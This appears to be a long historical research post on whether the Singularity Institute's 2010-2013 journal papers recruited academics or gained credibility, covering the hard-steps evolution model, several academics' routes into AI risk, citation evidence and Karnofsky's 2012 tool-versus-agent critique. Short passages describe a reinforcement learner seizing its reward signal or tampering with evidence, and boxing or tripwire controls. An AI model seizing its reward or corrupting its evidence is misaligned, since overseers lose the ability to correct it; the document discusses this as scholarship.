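Followers of SSA can still learn from evolution by looking at traits that observers didn't need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom gave the example of echolocation. If we had been undecided whether it evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth would favour the second view by a hundred to one. Humans could have evolved without bats, so there is no selection effect to correct for.

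Intelligence in other animals can serve the same purpose. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Evolution therefore developed complex learning several times from that simple starting point, including in lines our existence didn't depend on. This is good evidence that evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system didn't need extraordinary luck.

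It leaves open how hard the steps before and after were. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once among the ancestors of these animals, so their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some hidden feature that made later intelligence possible, much as eyes in very different animals rely on some of the same ancient genes. In slides on the same argument, Shulman suggested that the ancestor's brain design might have been unusually easy to extend. No other species has reached a human level of intelligence, which might be because the last step is very hard, or because the first species to take it becomes the dominant tool-user and drives its closest competitors extinct, as humans did with the other hominids.

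It is also uncertain whether more of an octopus's kind of intelligence would lead to ours. Chess programs beat the best human players, but nobody could turn one into a general intelligence by extending it.

### The time left over

The other evidence is the timing of our appearance. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in the 1980s that this timing suggests intelligent life is probably very rare. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than a planet has available, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually took much longer, it would almost never appear, but the rare successes would have to fall inside the habitable period, as ours did. Carter's conclusion weakens the argument from evolution.

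The same dates can also limit how many improbable steps there were. Shulman and Bostrom borrowed an illustration from Hanson, in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, two of the locks take a small fraction of an hour, and the other three take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but in a typical success the three hard locks take 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and you can't tell from these times which was the hardest. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in the cases where someone opened all five in time.

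Shulman and Bostrom use a simple rule for this. Suppose that evolution has to take *n* very hard steps in order, each with a small and constant chance of happening in any year. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable window of length *T*, the share that has finished by time *t* is therefore

*(t/T)ⁿ*

The difficulty of the individual steps has cancelled out, and only their number matters. On average the last step comes at *nT/(n + 1)*, which leaves

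*T − nT/(n + 1) = T/(n + 1)*

One can also picture *n* darts landing at random on a line and cutting it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The last piece represents the time left over.

If Earth's window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion years of it remain, intelligence arrived after 4.4 billion years, or 80% of the window.

| Hard steps (*n*) | Expected time left, *T/(n + 1)* | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth, 0.8ⁿ |
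|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 14 | 370 million years | 4% |
| 100 | 54 million years | about 2 in 10 billion |

A model with four hard steps fits best. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit at fewer than eight, citing Hanson's figure of 21% for seven steps. That limit is rather soft, since outcomes with a 21% chance are common. The usual 5% standard in statistics would exclude only 14 or more steps. But the model rules out hundreds of hard steps, so selection effects can't have sped up the whole of our evolution.

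The limit depends heavily on how long Earth would have stayed habitable. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in a footnote that a billion more years is best seen as an upper bound, especially for large animals. If only 200 million years were left, the same formula would give a best fit of about 22 steps.

The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step after the human line split from the chimpanzee line about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps in all, the last might have happened just before intelligence appeared, but the other six would be scattered at random over 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six falls in the last 6 million years is 6 × 6 ÷ 4,400, or less than 1%.

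However, the model limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates. Its importance for AI depends on which step it was. Engineers can ignore the origin of life, because they don't need to invent cells. But if the hard step was the design of the neuron or the last step to human thought, they may have to solve the same problem without the countless planets evolution had to try it on. Shulman and Bostrom thought most of the steps relevant to AI came after the first nervous systems, the period for which the evidence from octopuses and crows is most reassuring.

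Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects do not seriously weaken the argument from evolution. SIA supports it strongly, and SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. The argument also depends on the premise that human engineers could fairly soon achieve what took evolution billions of years, which they mostly did not address.

Chalmers called their discussion thorough and said he was fairly sympathetic to SIA. But he decided to give his evolutionary argument "a secondary role" because of worries about selection effects and the complexity of evolution. He would now rely mainly on brain emulation to support premise 1, though he said it is the route to human-level AI that leads least directly to anything more intelligent.

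## Did the papers bring academics into the work?

One of Muehlhauser's original reasons for writing in journals was that able outsiders might read about Friendly AI in a form they trusted and then make some progress on it. An outsider who reads a paper can do several things with it. In rising order of effort, they can:

- cite it, which takes a minute and may be hostile or merely polite;
- write a reply, which means working through the argument;
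- return to the subject later, when no editor is asking them to;
- join the effort, by changing their own research or taking a job in the field.

Effort isn't agreement. Robin Hanson has returned to the subject for decades and still rejects much of what the institute believed.

A paper also can't have drawn an academic into the work if they were already involved when it appeared. For example, if someone had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years before commenting on an institute chapter, the chapter didn't draw them in.

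### Seven people and their routes

Hanson wrote about the economics of brain emulation in 1994, six years before the institute existed. He and Yudkowsky later shared the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued for weeks in late 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. They argued about it again in person in 2011, and MIRI (2013) published the debate as a book. James Miller, the economist with a chapter in the Springer volume, had also contributed a guest post to the 2008 debate before he wrote his chapter.

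Hanson replied in print three times. He answered Miller in the Springer book, according to the editors' *table of contents*, and also answered Muehlhauser and Salamon. Imprint Academic lists his commentary on Chalmers, "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict". In 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated minds, and began a three-year project on how AI might develop, paid for by the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Narrative Revised Budget*, the funding covers a quarter of his academic-year salary and half of his summer salary, about $106,000 in all. His own list of interviews, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes several about AI risk from the spring of 2023, one of them titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". He would probably have done nearly as much of this if Muehlhauser and Salamon had never written their chapter.

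Chalmers came to the work through Yudkowsky's website and the 2009 Summit, though he was interested in the subject before either. He has since returned to it. In 2024 he co-wrote a report on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and in 2025 he proposed a research programme for identifying something like beliefs and desires in the internal workings of AI systems. The arrival of capable language models explains his return better than anything the institute published.

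McDermott became involved through Chalmers's article, which he read before publication. He wrote his technical replies, corresponded with Muehlhauser about one of them, and then seems to have dropped the subject.

Allen and Wallach had published *Moral Machines* in 2009, so they had settled views on machine ethics before they commented on anything in the Springer book. Allen doesn't seem to have taken up superhuman AI again, but Wallach did. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave him a grant for workshops on keeping autonomous machines under control. The Singularity Institute's side did little to bring machine ethics and AI risk research together. A LessWrong reading list from the time, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, leaves out most machine ethics literature that doesn't discuss AI as a threat to human existence.

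Hutter had been working on a mathematical theory of general intelligence since about 2000, and he replied to Chalmers in the symposium. His later work is the most interesting of the seven for judging the papers, because his group used one of them, "Learning What to Value". The research associate Daniel Dewey wrote this 2011 conference paper in Hutter's mathematical framework.

Dewey started from reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward signal. A clever enough machine has a reason to seize control of the signal instead of doing the task. Dewey proposed that the machine should be unsure what it is supposed to value. It gives a probability to each candidate utility function *U*, changes those probabilities as it learns, and scores a possible future by

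*score = Σ P(U | evidence) × U(future)*

The reward signal is no longer the goal, so the machine loses the simplest reason to seize it. It might still gain by tampering with the evidence to make it support a utility function that is easy to satisfy. In 2016 Hutter and his doctoral student Tom Everitt took up the idea in a paper on value reinforcement learning. They treated rewards as evidence about the right utility function, and restricted the machine's actions so that it had nothing to gain from corrupting that evidence. Two years later they and Gary Lea published a review of the literature on the safety of general AI.

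Hutter joined the effort, at least through his students, and the research drew on one of the institute's nineteen peer-reviewed publications. It was a technical paper from a specialist conference, and the people who used it already understood its technical language. But Muehlhauser had mostly been thinking of papers that explained the institute's case to newcomers.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also joined. He had worked mainly on biometrics, the identification of people from their bodies or behaviour. In March 2012 a commenter under *Three new papers on AI risk* described him as a past visiting fellow of the institute, so the fellowship preceded his papers with Fox. He has since written a book on artificial superintelligence and edited another with Miller, Stuart Armstrong of the FHI and Victor Callaghan. A fellowship, where people spend weeks together,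 seems to explain his involvement better than a paper does.

| Person | Route to the subject | Printed replies | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | His own work from 1994; blog debate in 2008 | To Muehlhauser and Salamon, Miller, and Chalmers | Returned often |
| Chalmers | Interest from the early 1990s; Yudkowsky's website; the 2009 Summit | To his commentators | Returned |
| McDermott | Chalmers's article | To Chalmers | No known return |
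| Allen | Machine ethics | To Yudkowsky; to Omohundro, with Wallach | No known return |
| Wallach | Machine ethics | To Omohundro, with Allen | Returned |
| Hutter | His own theory of general intelligence | To Chalmers | Joined, mainly through his students |
| Yampolskiy | Visiting fellowship | None to the institute; he wrote papers with one of its associates | Joined |

None of the seven seems to have come to the subject through a paper that the institute published between 2010 and 2013. This is only weak evidence that the papers failed to bring academics in. Editors look for commentators who already have a view, so a list of commentators is a bad place to find newcomers, such as a student who changed her plans after reading a preprint in 2012.

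### The names offered in 2012

Vance had asked Muehlhauser for examples of such people. He told her that he was slowly surveying the main figures working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He said many of them had been "hugely influenced" by Yudkowsky's two 2008 chapters or by Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He felt free to name only Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, and he credited "Astronomical Waste" with influencing both.

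Both did much more than write a reply. Beckstead wrote his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers on the importance of shaping the far future, then worked at the FHI and at Open Philanthropy. In 2007, Matheny had published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and then the RAND Corporation, a large policy institute.

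"Astronomical Waste" is a short article that Bostrom published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. It concerns the huge number of people who could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, but Bostrom showed that safety matters far more than speed. If the resources last at least a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses no more than 1% of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth at least as much as arriving ten million years sooner.

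Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI. It persuades people who accept its utilitarian premises that preventing extinction is enormously important, but they still have to decide what is most likely to cause it. The two people Muehlhauser names are good evidence that a journal article can change what able people do with their lives, but they aren't evidence about the institute's articles, because Bostrom didn't work there and wrote this one seven years before the institute's push to publish.

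Yudkowsky's 2008 chapters do make the institute's case, so the survey might have been better evidence if Muehlhauser had also asked people who hadn't joined. It missed readers who were unmoved by the chapters, and those who agreed but went back to their own work. This is a selection effect of the kind that Shulman and Bostrom had discussed in their paper on evolution. The survey also covered years too early to judge the new papers, most of which were only just appearing.

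One reader in the same thread wrote that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, though he hadn't discovered these issues only through them. He thought this was partly because of peer review, but mostly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained in a way that little else was. If he was right about himself, a careful essay on a website might have had much the same effect.

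### The Rutgers dissertation

The dissertation that Shulman had praised in April 2011 for crediting the unreviewed *Creating Friendly AI* suggests the opposite. It was by someone else at Rutgers and is almost certainly Evan Williams's *Ethics under moral neutrality* (2011). The subject and year match Shulman's description, and PhilArchive's *References in* page for the dissertation lists both *Creating Friendly AI* and Mill's *On Liberty*, which Shulman had also mentioned.

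Williams asked what people should do when they don't know which moral theory is true. He argued that some actions are good bets under a very wide range of theories, including theories that contradict each other and theories nobody has thought of yet. His main example is giving people more of what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. Because these are useful for almost any purpose, people with more of them are better able to bring about good results, whatever "good" turns out to mean. Williams used this argument to defend some liberal policies with fewer moral assumptions than philosophers usually need.

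The reasoning is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Both rely on resources being useful for nearly any goal, which Omohundro thought made machines dangerous and Williams thought made freedom valuable. Williams, a philosopher, had built on an idea from this area and credited a text that no referee had approved.

But he didn't join. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists his specialities as moral uncertainty and varieties of consequentialism. The articles it lists are about ethics, including one arguing that our society is probably guilty of some terrible wrong without knowing it, and none is about AI. His case shows that an unreviewed report could influence a philosopher's work, as Muehlhauser had claimed in his April 2011 post, but not that the report brought him any closer to the institute.

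It also happened in the department where Beckstead was a student. So two of the very few known examples from philosophy come from one place, where people could have handed each other these texts.

### What citations can show

Citations would be easier to collect than life stories, but the totals mix citations from newcomers with citations from people already involved in the work. The institute's researchers cited each other, and the FHI cited the institute, so a paper can have a respectable number of citations without reaching anyone new.

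*Creating Friendly AI* had six citations on PhilArchive in November 2025. PhilArchive mainly indexes philosophy, so a wider database would find more. In the same list, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* had 2,875. Six is very few for a text ranked beside Mill and Rawls in one dissertation, which shows that one reader's enthusiasm is a poor measure of a text's reach.

The first entry on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, because the human brain is a complex system of a kind that nobody can model well enough to reproduce on a computer. Their citation comes from outside the institute's circle, ten years after the preprint, and they reject the chapter's first claim. It can be worth more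 than a friendly citation because it shows that critics thought the work worth rejecting.

In 2014, Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of long-term history, published a four-page review of the Springer volume edited by Eden and colleagues. The review appeared in *Minds and Machines*, one of the two journals that Muehlhauser had recommended for the institute's own papers.

Whether critics of the institute's thesis feel obliged to address its papers is a better test than a total. Thorstad's paper, for example, attacks the singularity hypothesis, which Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote their chapter to defend. The table counts some of the works in his reference list but leaves out other writers on the subject, such as Good, Kurzweil and Russell.

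| Group | Works cited |
|---|---|
| The institute's nineteen peer-reviewed publications | 0 |
| Unreviewed texts by Yudkowsky | 3 |
| Works by Bostrom alone | 3 |
| Chalmers's article and reply | 2 |
| Other papers from the Chalmers symposium | 6 |
| Other chapters from the Springer volume | 3 |

The three chapters are by Modis, Loosemore and Goertzel, and the chairs of the AI association's panel. Thorstad also cites the volume as a whole, so he had evidently used the book but didn't need the institute's chapters. The texts by Yudkowsky are two early web essays and his 2013 report on the returns to improving intelligence, which the institute published itself. The closest item on the list to an institute paper is a later article about AI races that Shulman wrote with Armstrong and Bostrom.

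This is one philosopher's bibliography, and another critic might have cited different works. Thorstad isn't a complete outsider, since he thanks an audience at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to people who worry about existential risk. If anything, that makes the count of zero more striking, because he was well placed to know the Singularity Institute's work.

### Bostrom's article and book

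All three of Bostrom's works on Thorstad's list appeared between 2012 and 2014, and two of them cover the same ground as the institute's papers. "The Superintelligent Will" came out in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. According to the abstract in *Three new papers on AI risk*, it defends two claims:

- the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal;
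- the instrumental convergence thesis, that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals.

Neither idea was new. The orthogonality thesis denies that a very intelligent machine would necessarily be wise and kind, and Muehlhauser and Helm denied this in the same year. Omohundro had already argued for most of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's contribution was to name both claims and state each one carefully, with its qualifications, in fifteen pages, so that a critic can reject one and accept the other. Muehlhauser and Helm had spread their version across thought experiments, neuroscience and a proposal about ideal preferences, which makes their chapter more interesting but harder to criticize.

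Bostrom's colleagues quickly adopted the names. An FHI paper, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, defends the orthogonality thesis in more detail. It notes that Bostrom didn't rest the thesis on Hume's theory that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so a philosopher who rejects that theory can't dismiss the thesis on that ground. Thorstad's use of the names is stronger evidence of uptake than a paper by Bostrom's colleagues, because he treats the two theses as premises of the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, which he credits to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

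Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a compact overview for people waiting for the book. The chapter was the institute's main review paper and had appeared in print weeks earlier.

After 2014, critics usually responded to the book. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), an article in the journal *Foresight*, calls Bostrom's claim about superintelligent machines the basis of a "sub-discipline" of AI risk. It distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other technology, and points out that human intelligence has hardly changed while people have become far more capable. Yudkowsky had made the same observation in 2008 when he argued for an intelligence explosion.

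*Superintelligence* also brought some of the institute's work to people who never read its papers. Bostrom reused his and Shulman's estimate of the computing power needed to rerun evolution, and he discussed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length. A commenter in the June 2012 thread had predicted something like this. He thought an idea had to enter the academic literature only once, because it could then survive there independently. On that view, the institute's papers could have succeeded without anyone citing them, as long as Bostrom read them. But Bostrom hardly needed the papers to learn the institute's ideas, since he had been talking to Yudkowsky and Shulman for years and had written papers with both.

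Any of three things could explain why his versions did so much better. He was a professor at Oxford with a list of publications in philosophy journals. He wrote a whole book, for a major press, that ordinary readers could buy. The book also came out at a lucky moment, six months after Google bought the AI company DeepMind, when neural networks were improving fast and journalists wanted somebody to explain what might go wrong. All three favored him over the institute, so comparing the two can't show how much each one mattered.

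A fair comparison would need two groups with similar ideas and people, only one of which sent its work to journals, and no such pair exists. The institute's papers also came out alongside the Summit, the visiting fellowships and LessWrong, just as AI was starting to improve quickly. The institute could have gathered better evidence by asking every new contact what they had read first, and by sending some academics a preprint and others a web essay on the same point to see who replied. Even that would have measured only the first response, and some of the people who mattered most took years to be persuaded.

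### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was the most important AI researcher to take up the subject in these years. He and Peter Norvig had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, already had a section near the end on what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, dated 2010, discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk and mentions Omohundro's argument that even a harmless-looking chess program could be dangerous.

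This is probably the best citation that any of the institute's nineteen publications received. Students around the world used the book, and most of them would not have gone looking for Friendly AI. It was also the kind of uptake Muehlhauser wanted, from the sort of AI researcher Yudkowsky considered his real audience. But the chapter was written in 2005, and the textbook went to press before the institute's publishing campaign began. Norvig had also spoken at the Singularity Summit, so the chapter may not have been his first contact with the institute.

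In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell dates his public commitment to a 2013 talk at a London art gallery, where he suggested that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. In the spring of 2014 he put his name to a newspaper article on the subject with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, and that year he also wrote an enthusiastic endorsement for the cover of *Superintelligence*. He fully joined the work in 2016, when he founded a research centre at Berkeley on keeping AI compatible with human interests. The centre has since trained a good number of researchers.

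By the 2013 talk, he had known of Yudkowsky's argument for at least three years and had been asking the question for eighteen. The chapter might have helped make an interesting question urgent, but the improvement in AI around 2012 might have done that on its own. He doesn't single out the institute's papers in his account, and he may not know how much each influence contributed.

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, wrote for the symposium on Chalmers in 2012 and published an introductory book, *The Technological Singularity*, in 2015. The academic format does seem to have helped him go further into the subject, though the paper under discussion was Chalmers's, not the Institute's.

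### What philosophers argue with now

Thorstad treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the two leading philosophical defenders of the singularity hypothesis and focuses on how fast their arguments need intelligence to grow. He points out that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and would still take 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Bostrom's book has a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

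Thorstad's main argument against growth of this kind is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. Progress per unit of research fell by a factor of 18.

This is much better evidence than Chalmers had for his proportionality thesis or his critics had against it, and it bears directly on the question that Muehlhauser and Salamon left open. But it may not support Thorstad as clearly as he thinks. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years is about 21.5 doublings, and 18 to the power of 1/21.5 is about 1.14, so each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before. If computers were doing the research, and every doubling of their power doubled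 the work they could do, they could easily do the extra 14% and the doublings would come faster and faster.

Thorstad's other objections also apply to this reply. Chip designers need factories and experiments as well as thought, so a part of the process that doesn't speed up may hold back the rest. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Computing capacity grew about 33 million times over in fifty years of doubling, but only an odd definition of intelligence would make machines 33 million times more intelligent. His case is strongest when he combines these points, and it is more precise than anything the sceptics contributed to the Springer volume.

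He notes that several recent writers, including Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, both then at Open Philanthropy, have tried to show that AI is an existential risk without relying on a singularity. He approves, but thinks they have more to prove, because if machines improve slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, and it's less obvious that any machine could defeat everyone else.

Other philosophers have returned to the intelligence explosion with new evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the paper's estimates, the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which they use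 it about 10-fold, so the number of AI "researchers" that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. If AI research effort ever equals the human total, and these rates roughly hold, it will far exceed the human contribution within a year or two.

In effect, this answers the fishing pond analogy. Ideas can get harder to find, as Thorstad says, and progress can still speed up if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. The estimates could be wrong in several places, and MacAskill and his co-author expect some of the trends to run into limits on power, chips and data. But they start from measured growth in systems that companies already sell, while Muehlhauser and Salamon had to start from the size of a chimpanzee's brain.

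## Did the papers make the institute more credible, and why did it change course?

The papers might have improved the institute's reputation even if they recruited few academics. The best test of this is GiveWell's view of the institute, because Karnofsky judged it before and after its push to publish and wrote down his reasons each time.

Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, though he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell, 2010). When he interviewed the staff in February 2011, he already agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that they could do anything about it. He saw few achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercial products or publications. The institute's publications were in philosophy, a field whose relevance he questioned.

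Karnofsky didn't think the mission required any of these things. But he thought people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders could recognise, and that trying would test their intuitions. The staff answered that their push to publish in traditional academic journals was one such attempt. They were warier of products, because general knowledge about building AI might help somebody build an unfriendly one. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless areas to start with. The staff also blamed their thin record on changes of plan. Yudkowsky had been designing Flare, a programming language that might have impressed people, but he decided it was the wrong problem.

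So the staff had accepted journal publication as a test of their ability, and Karnofsky said he would wait for the results.

### Donors who didn't need the papers

Karnofsky then talked to Jaan Tallinn. The staff said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had become a donor after failing to find one. In the edited transcript of their phone call that May (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said his knowledge of its research was limited. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

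He was a lifelong programmer who had met the staff, and he vouched for them as very intelligent and immersed in the subject. He also wanted them to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a machine down if it misbehaved. Muehlhauser had argued two months earlier that many donors would value the institute more if it published in mainstream journals, but one of its most important donors had made up his mind without relying on peer review.

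Other supporters seem to have cared even less about credentials. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of those he met argued mainly that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity, because its goal was so important. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a huge enough payoff is supposed to outweigh any improbability. The staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected it too. But a list of publications could make little difference to a donor who accepted the argument.

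Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call with Tallinn. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. A precise, well-argued paper could in principle have resolved this sort of doubt, and Karnofsky had such a paper to read a year later.

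### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) published his full assessment on LessWrong on 11 May. He had read most of the Sequences and a large share of the institute's other public arguments, but he would not recommend it. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating.

His best-known objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, she asks for another. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. In Karnofsky's description, both programs begin by working out which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. They differ in the second step:

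- a tool shows *A* to the user, with the reasons for it and its likely results;
- an agent carries out *A*.

Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought people should expect the same of human-level AI. Such a tool could also help researchers test their ideas about safe agents before building one. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents with the right goals.

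Supporters had sent Karnofsky to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as the clearest and most recent statement of the institute's position. He found one relevant passage, where they mention that people might build an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, warn that this has its own dangers, and cite a paper on the subject. Karnofsky followed the reference and found that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took for granted that an Oracle would be an agent trapped in a box. He disputed that it would have to be an agent, and as far as he could tell, everyone had simply assumed it.

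This is the clearest known case of an influential outsider reading one of the new papers while deciding what to think of the institute. The paper didn't persuade him, but it made the gap easier to find because he could check a single sentence and its citation, which is much harder to do with hundreds of blog posts.

Karnofsky's other two objections were about the value of a theory of Friendly AI. Even if the institute had a proof that its machine was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched the machine on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a bad definition of security. Karnofsky also thought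 it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or meaningless as AI developed in ways nobody had foreseen. Both figures were intuitions, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first.

The rest of the critique was about competence. People had named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil to him as impressive supporters, but he knew of no public statement in which either endorsed the institute's specific views, and he gathered from their Summit talks that they disagreed with those views. He also cited the 2009 theft, which had cost the institute more than a fifth of that year's budget. The institute seemed to him to publish little per person, and he thought "publish more papers" was too vague a goal to hold anyone to.

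The academic effort had not yet impressed Karnofsky, whom the staff were trying to win over, so it fell short of the standard they had accepted in February 2011. The timing was a little unfair to them, because most of the new papers were still preprints in May 2012. But Karnofsky's main complaint was that nobody had clearly answered his objections, and a printed version of the same chapter would not have changed that.

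### How the institute answered

After reading a draft of the critique, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but never answered in "clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this admission strongly in the institute's favour. He also had a good impression of the new leadership and its monthly progress reports. So the institute gained some credibility with him in 2012, but mostly through candour and better management.

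In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described improvements at the institute, such as the fact that three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't been able to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. One reader, alarmed that the institute had neglected basic advice available in any handbook for non-profits, wondered whether its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers had a similar cause.

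Yudkowsky replied that calling a program a tool doesn't make it any easier to design safely, and that a tool with faulty mathematics would go wrong in much the same way as an agent. A systems administrator in the thread said he routinely writes programs that answer a question, and once one does so reliably, he lets it act without asking him, to save himself work. Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky by email a year earlier, imagining that someone might attach a trivial "master" program to a safe question-answerer. The program would ask the question-answerer what to do next and then do it.

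Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents was real, and the institute should have discussed it sooner. But companies have since connected language models to software that lets them act, for much the same reason the administrator gave, so Karnofsky's critics were right that people would turn tools into agents.

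In his full reply, Muehlhauser listed the two Springer chapters among the documents he had written to clarify the institute's arguments. But his examples of what the institute did better than the FHI were the Sequences, the Singularity Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky that had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. He conceded that the FHI published more and had the credibility of a university. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three projects but did not think they showed that the institute could handle so broad a mission, and neither man offered the papers as its most impressive achievement.

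### Sceptics, academics and supporters

Some sceptics used the lack of papers as an argument in itself. In the LessWrong debate of April 2011, a reader quoted an essayist who compared belief in the singularity to religion. The essayist noted that singularity advocates seemed uninterested in writing for peer-reviewed journals, and called the result "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's phrase for research that imitates the outward form of science without its rigour.

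Publishing would answer the literal complaint, but another reader pointed out that the psychologists Feynman criticised had published papers too. The essay's author also objected that nobody could test claims about the singularity, and publishing those claims in a journal wouldn't make them testable. Bringsjord and his co-authors (2011) called believers in the singularity fideists and doubted that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering. They posted the abstract of their chapter that July and were probably writing too early to take much account of the institute's own chapters, so their criticism is weak evidence about whether the papers could have changed their minds.

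The institute began with little credibility among academics. A LessWrong reader wrote in late 2011 that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. He argued that specialists in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work on Friendly AI, and that the publications on the institute's website were mostly high-level arguments. Shulman disputed the claim about academics' opinions but granted that the institute had no PhDs on staff and was poorly integrated with academia. He reported that Chalmers and several other philosophers considered its work on decision theory a major advance, though Chalmers was frustrated that nobody had done more to bring it to professional philosophers.

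If Shulman reported this accurately, a leading philosopher thought most highly of a part of the institute's research that had barely appeared in journals. That research was also technical, while most of the new papers made the general case for worrying about AI.

The economist James Miller also replied that he had a high opinion of Yudkowsky's writings and of Shulman's, including the paper on evolution and observation selection effects. Here an academic directly praised one of the nineteen publications, but Miller was already writing a book on the singularity and had been part of the discussion since 2008.

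Akop Nazaretyan's short review of Eden and colleagues' book lists only two references, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a book of his own. The review is better evidence that academics had begun to treat the singularity as a legitimate subject than that they thought more highly of the institute.

Supporters disagreed about whether papers of this kind would help. A researcher from another field, imagining that he had been sent one to referee, thought the institute was aiming too low and that many low-impact articles would do little for it. He would first have sent the boldest ideas to prominent journals that occasionally print strange things. Meanwhile, he would have published modest but unarguable results in specialist journals to convince people that he was sane. This was nearly the opposite of Muehlhauser's advice to start with less prestigious journals and work up.

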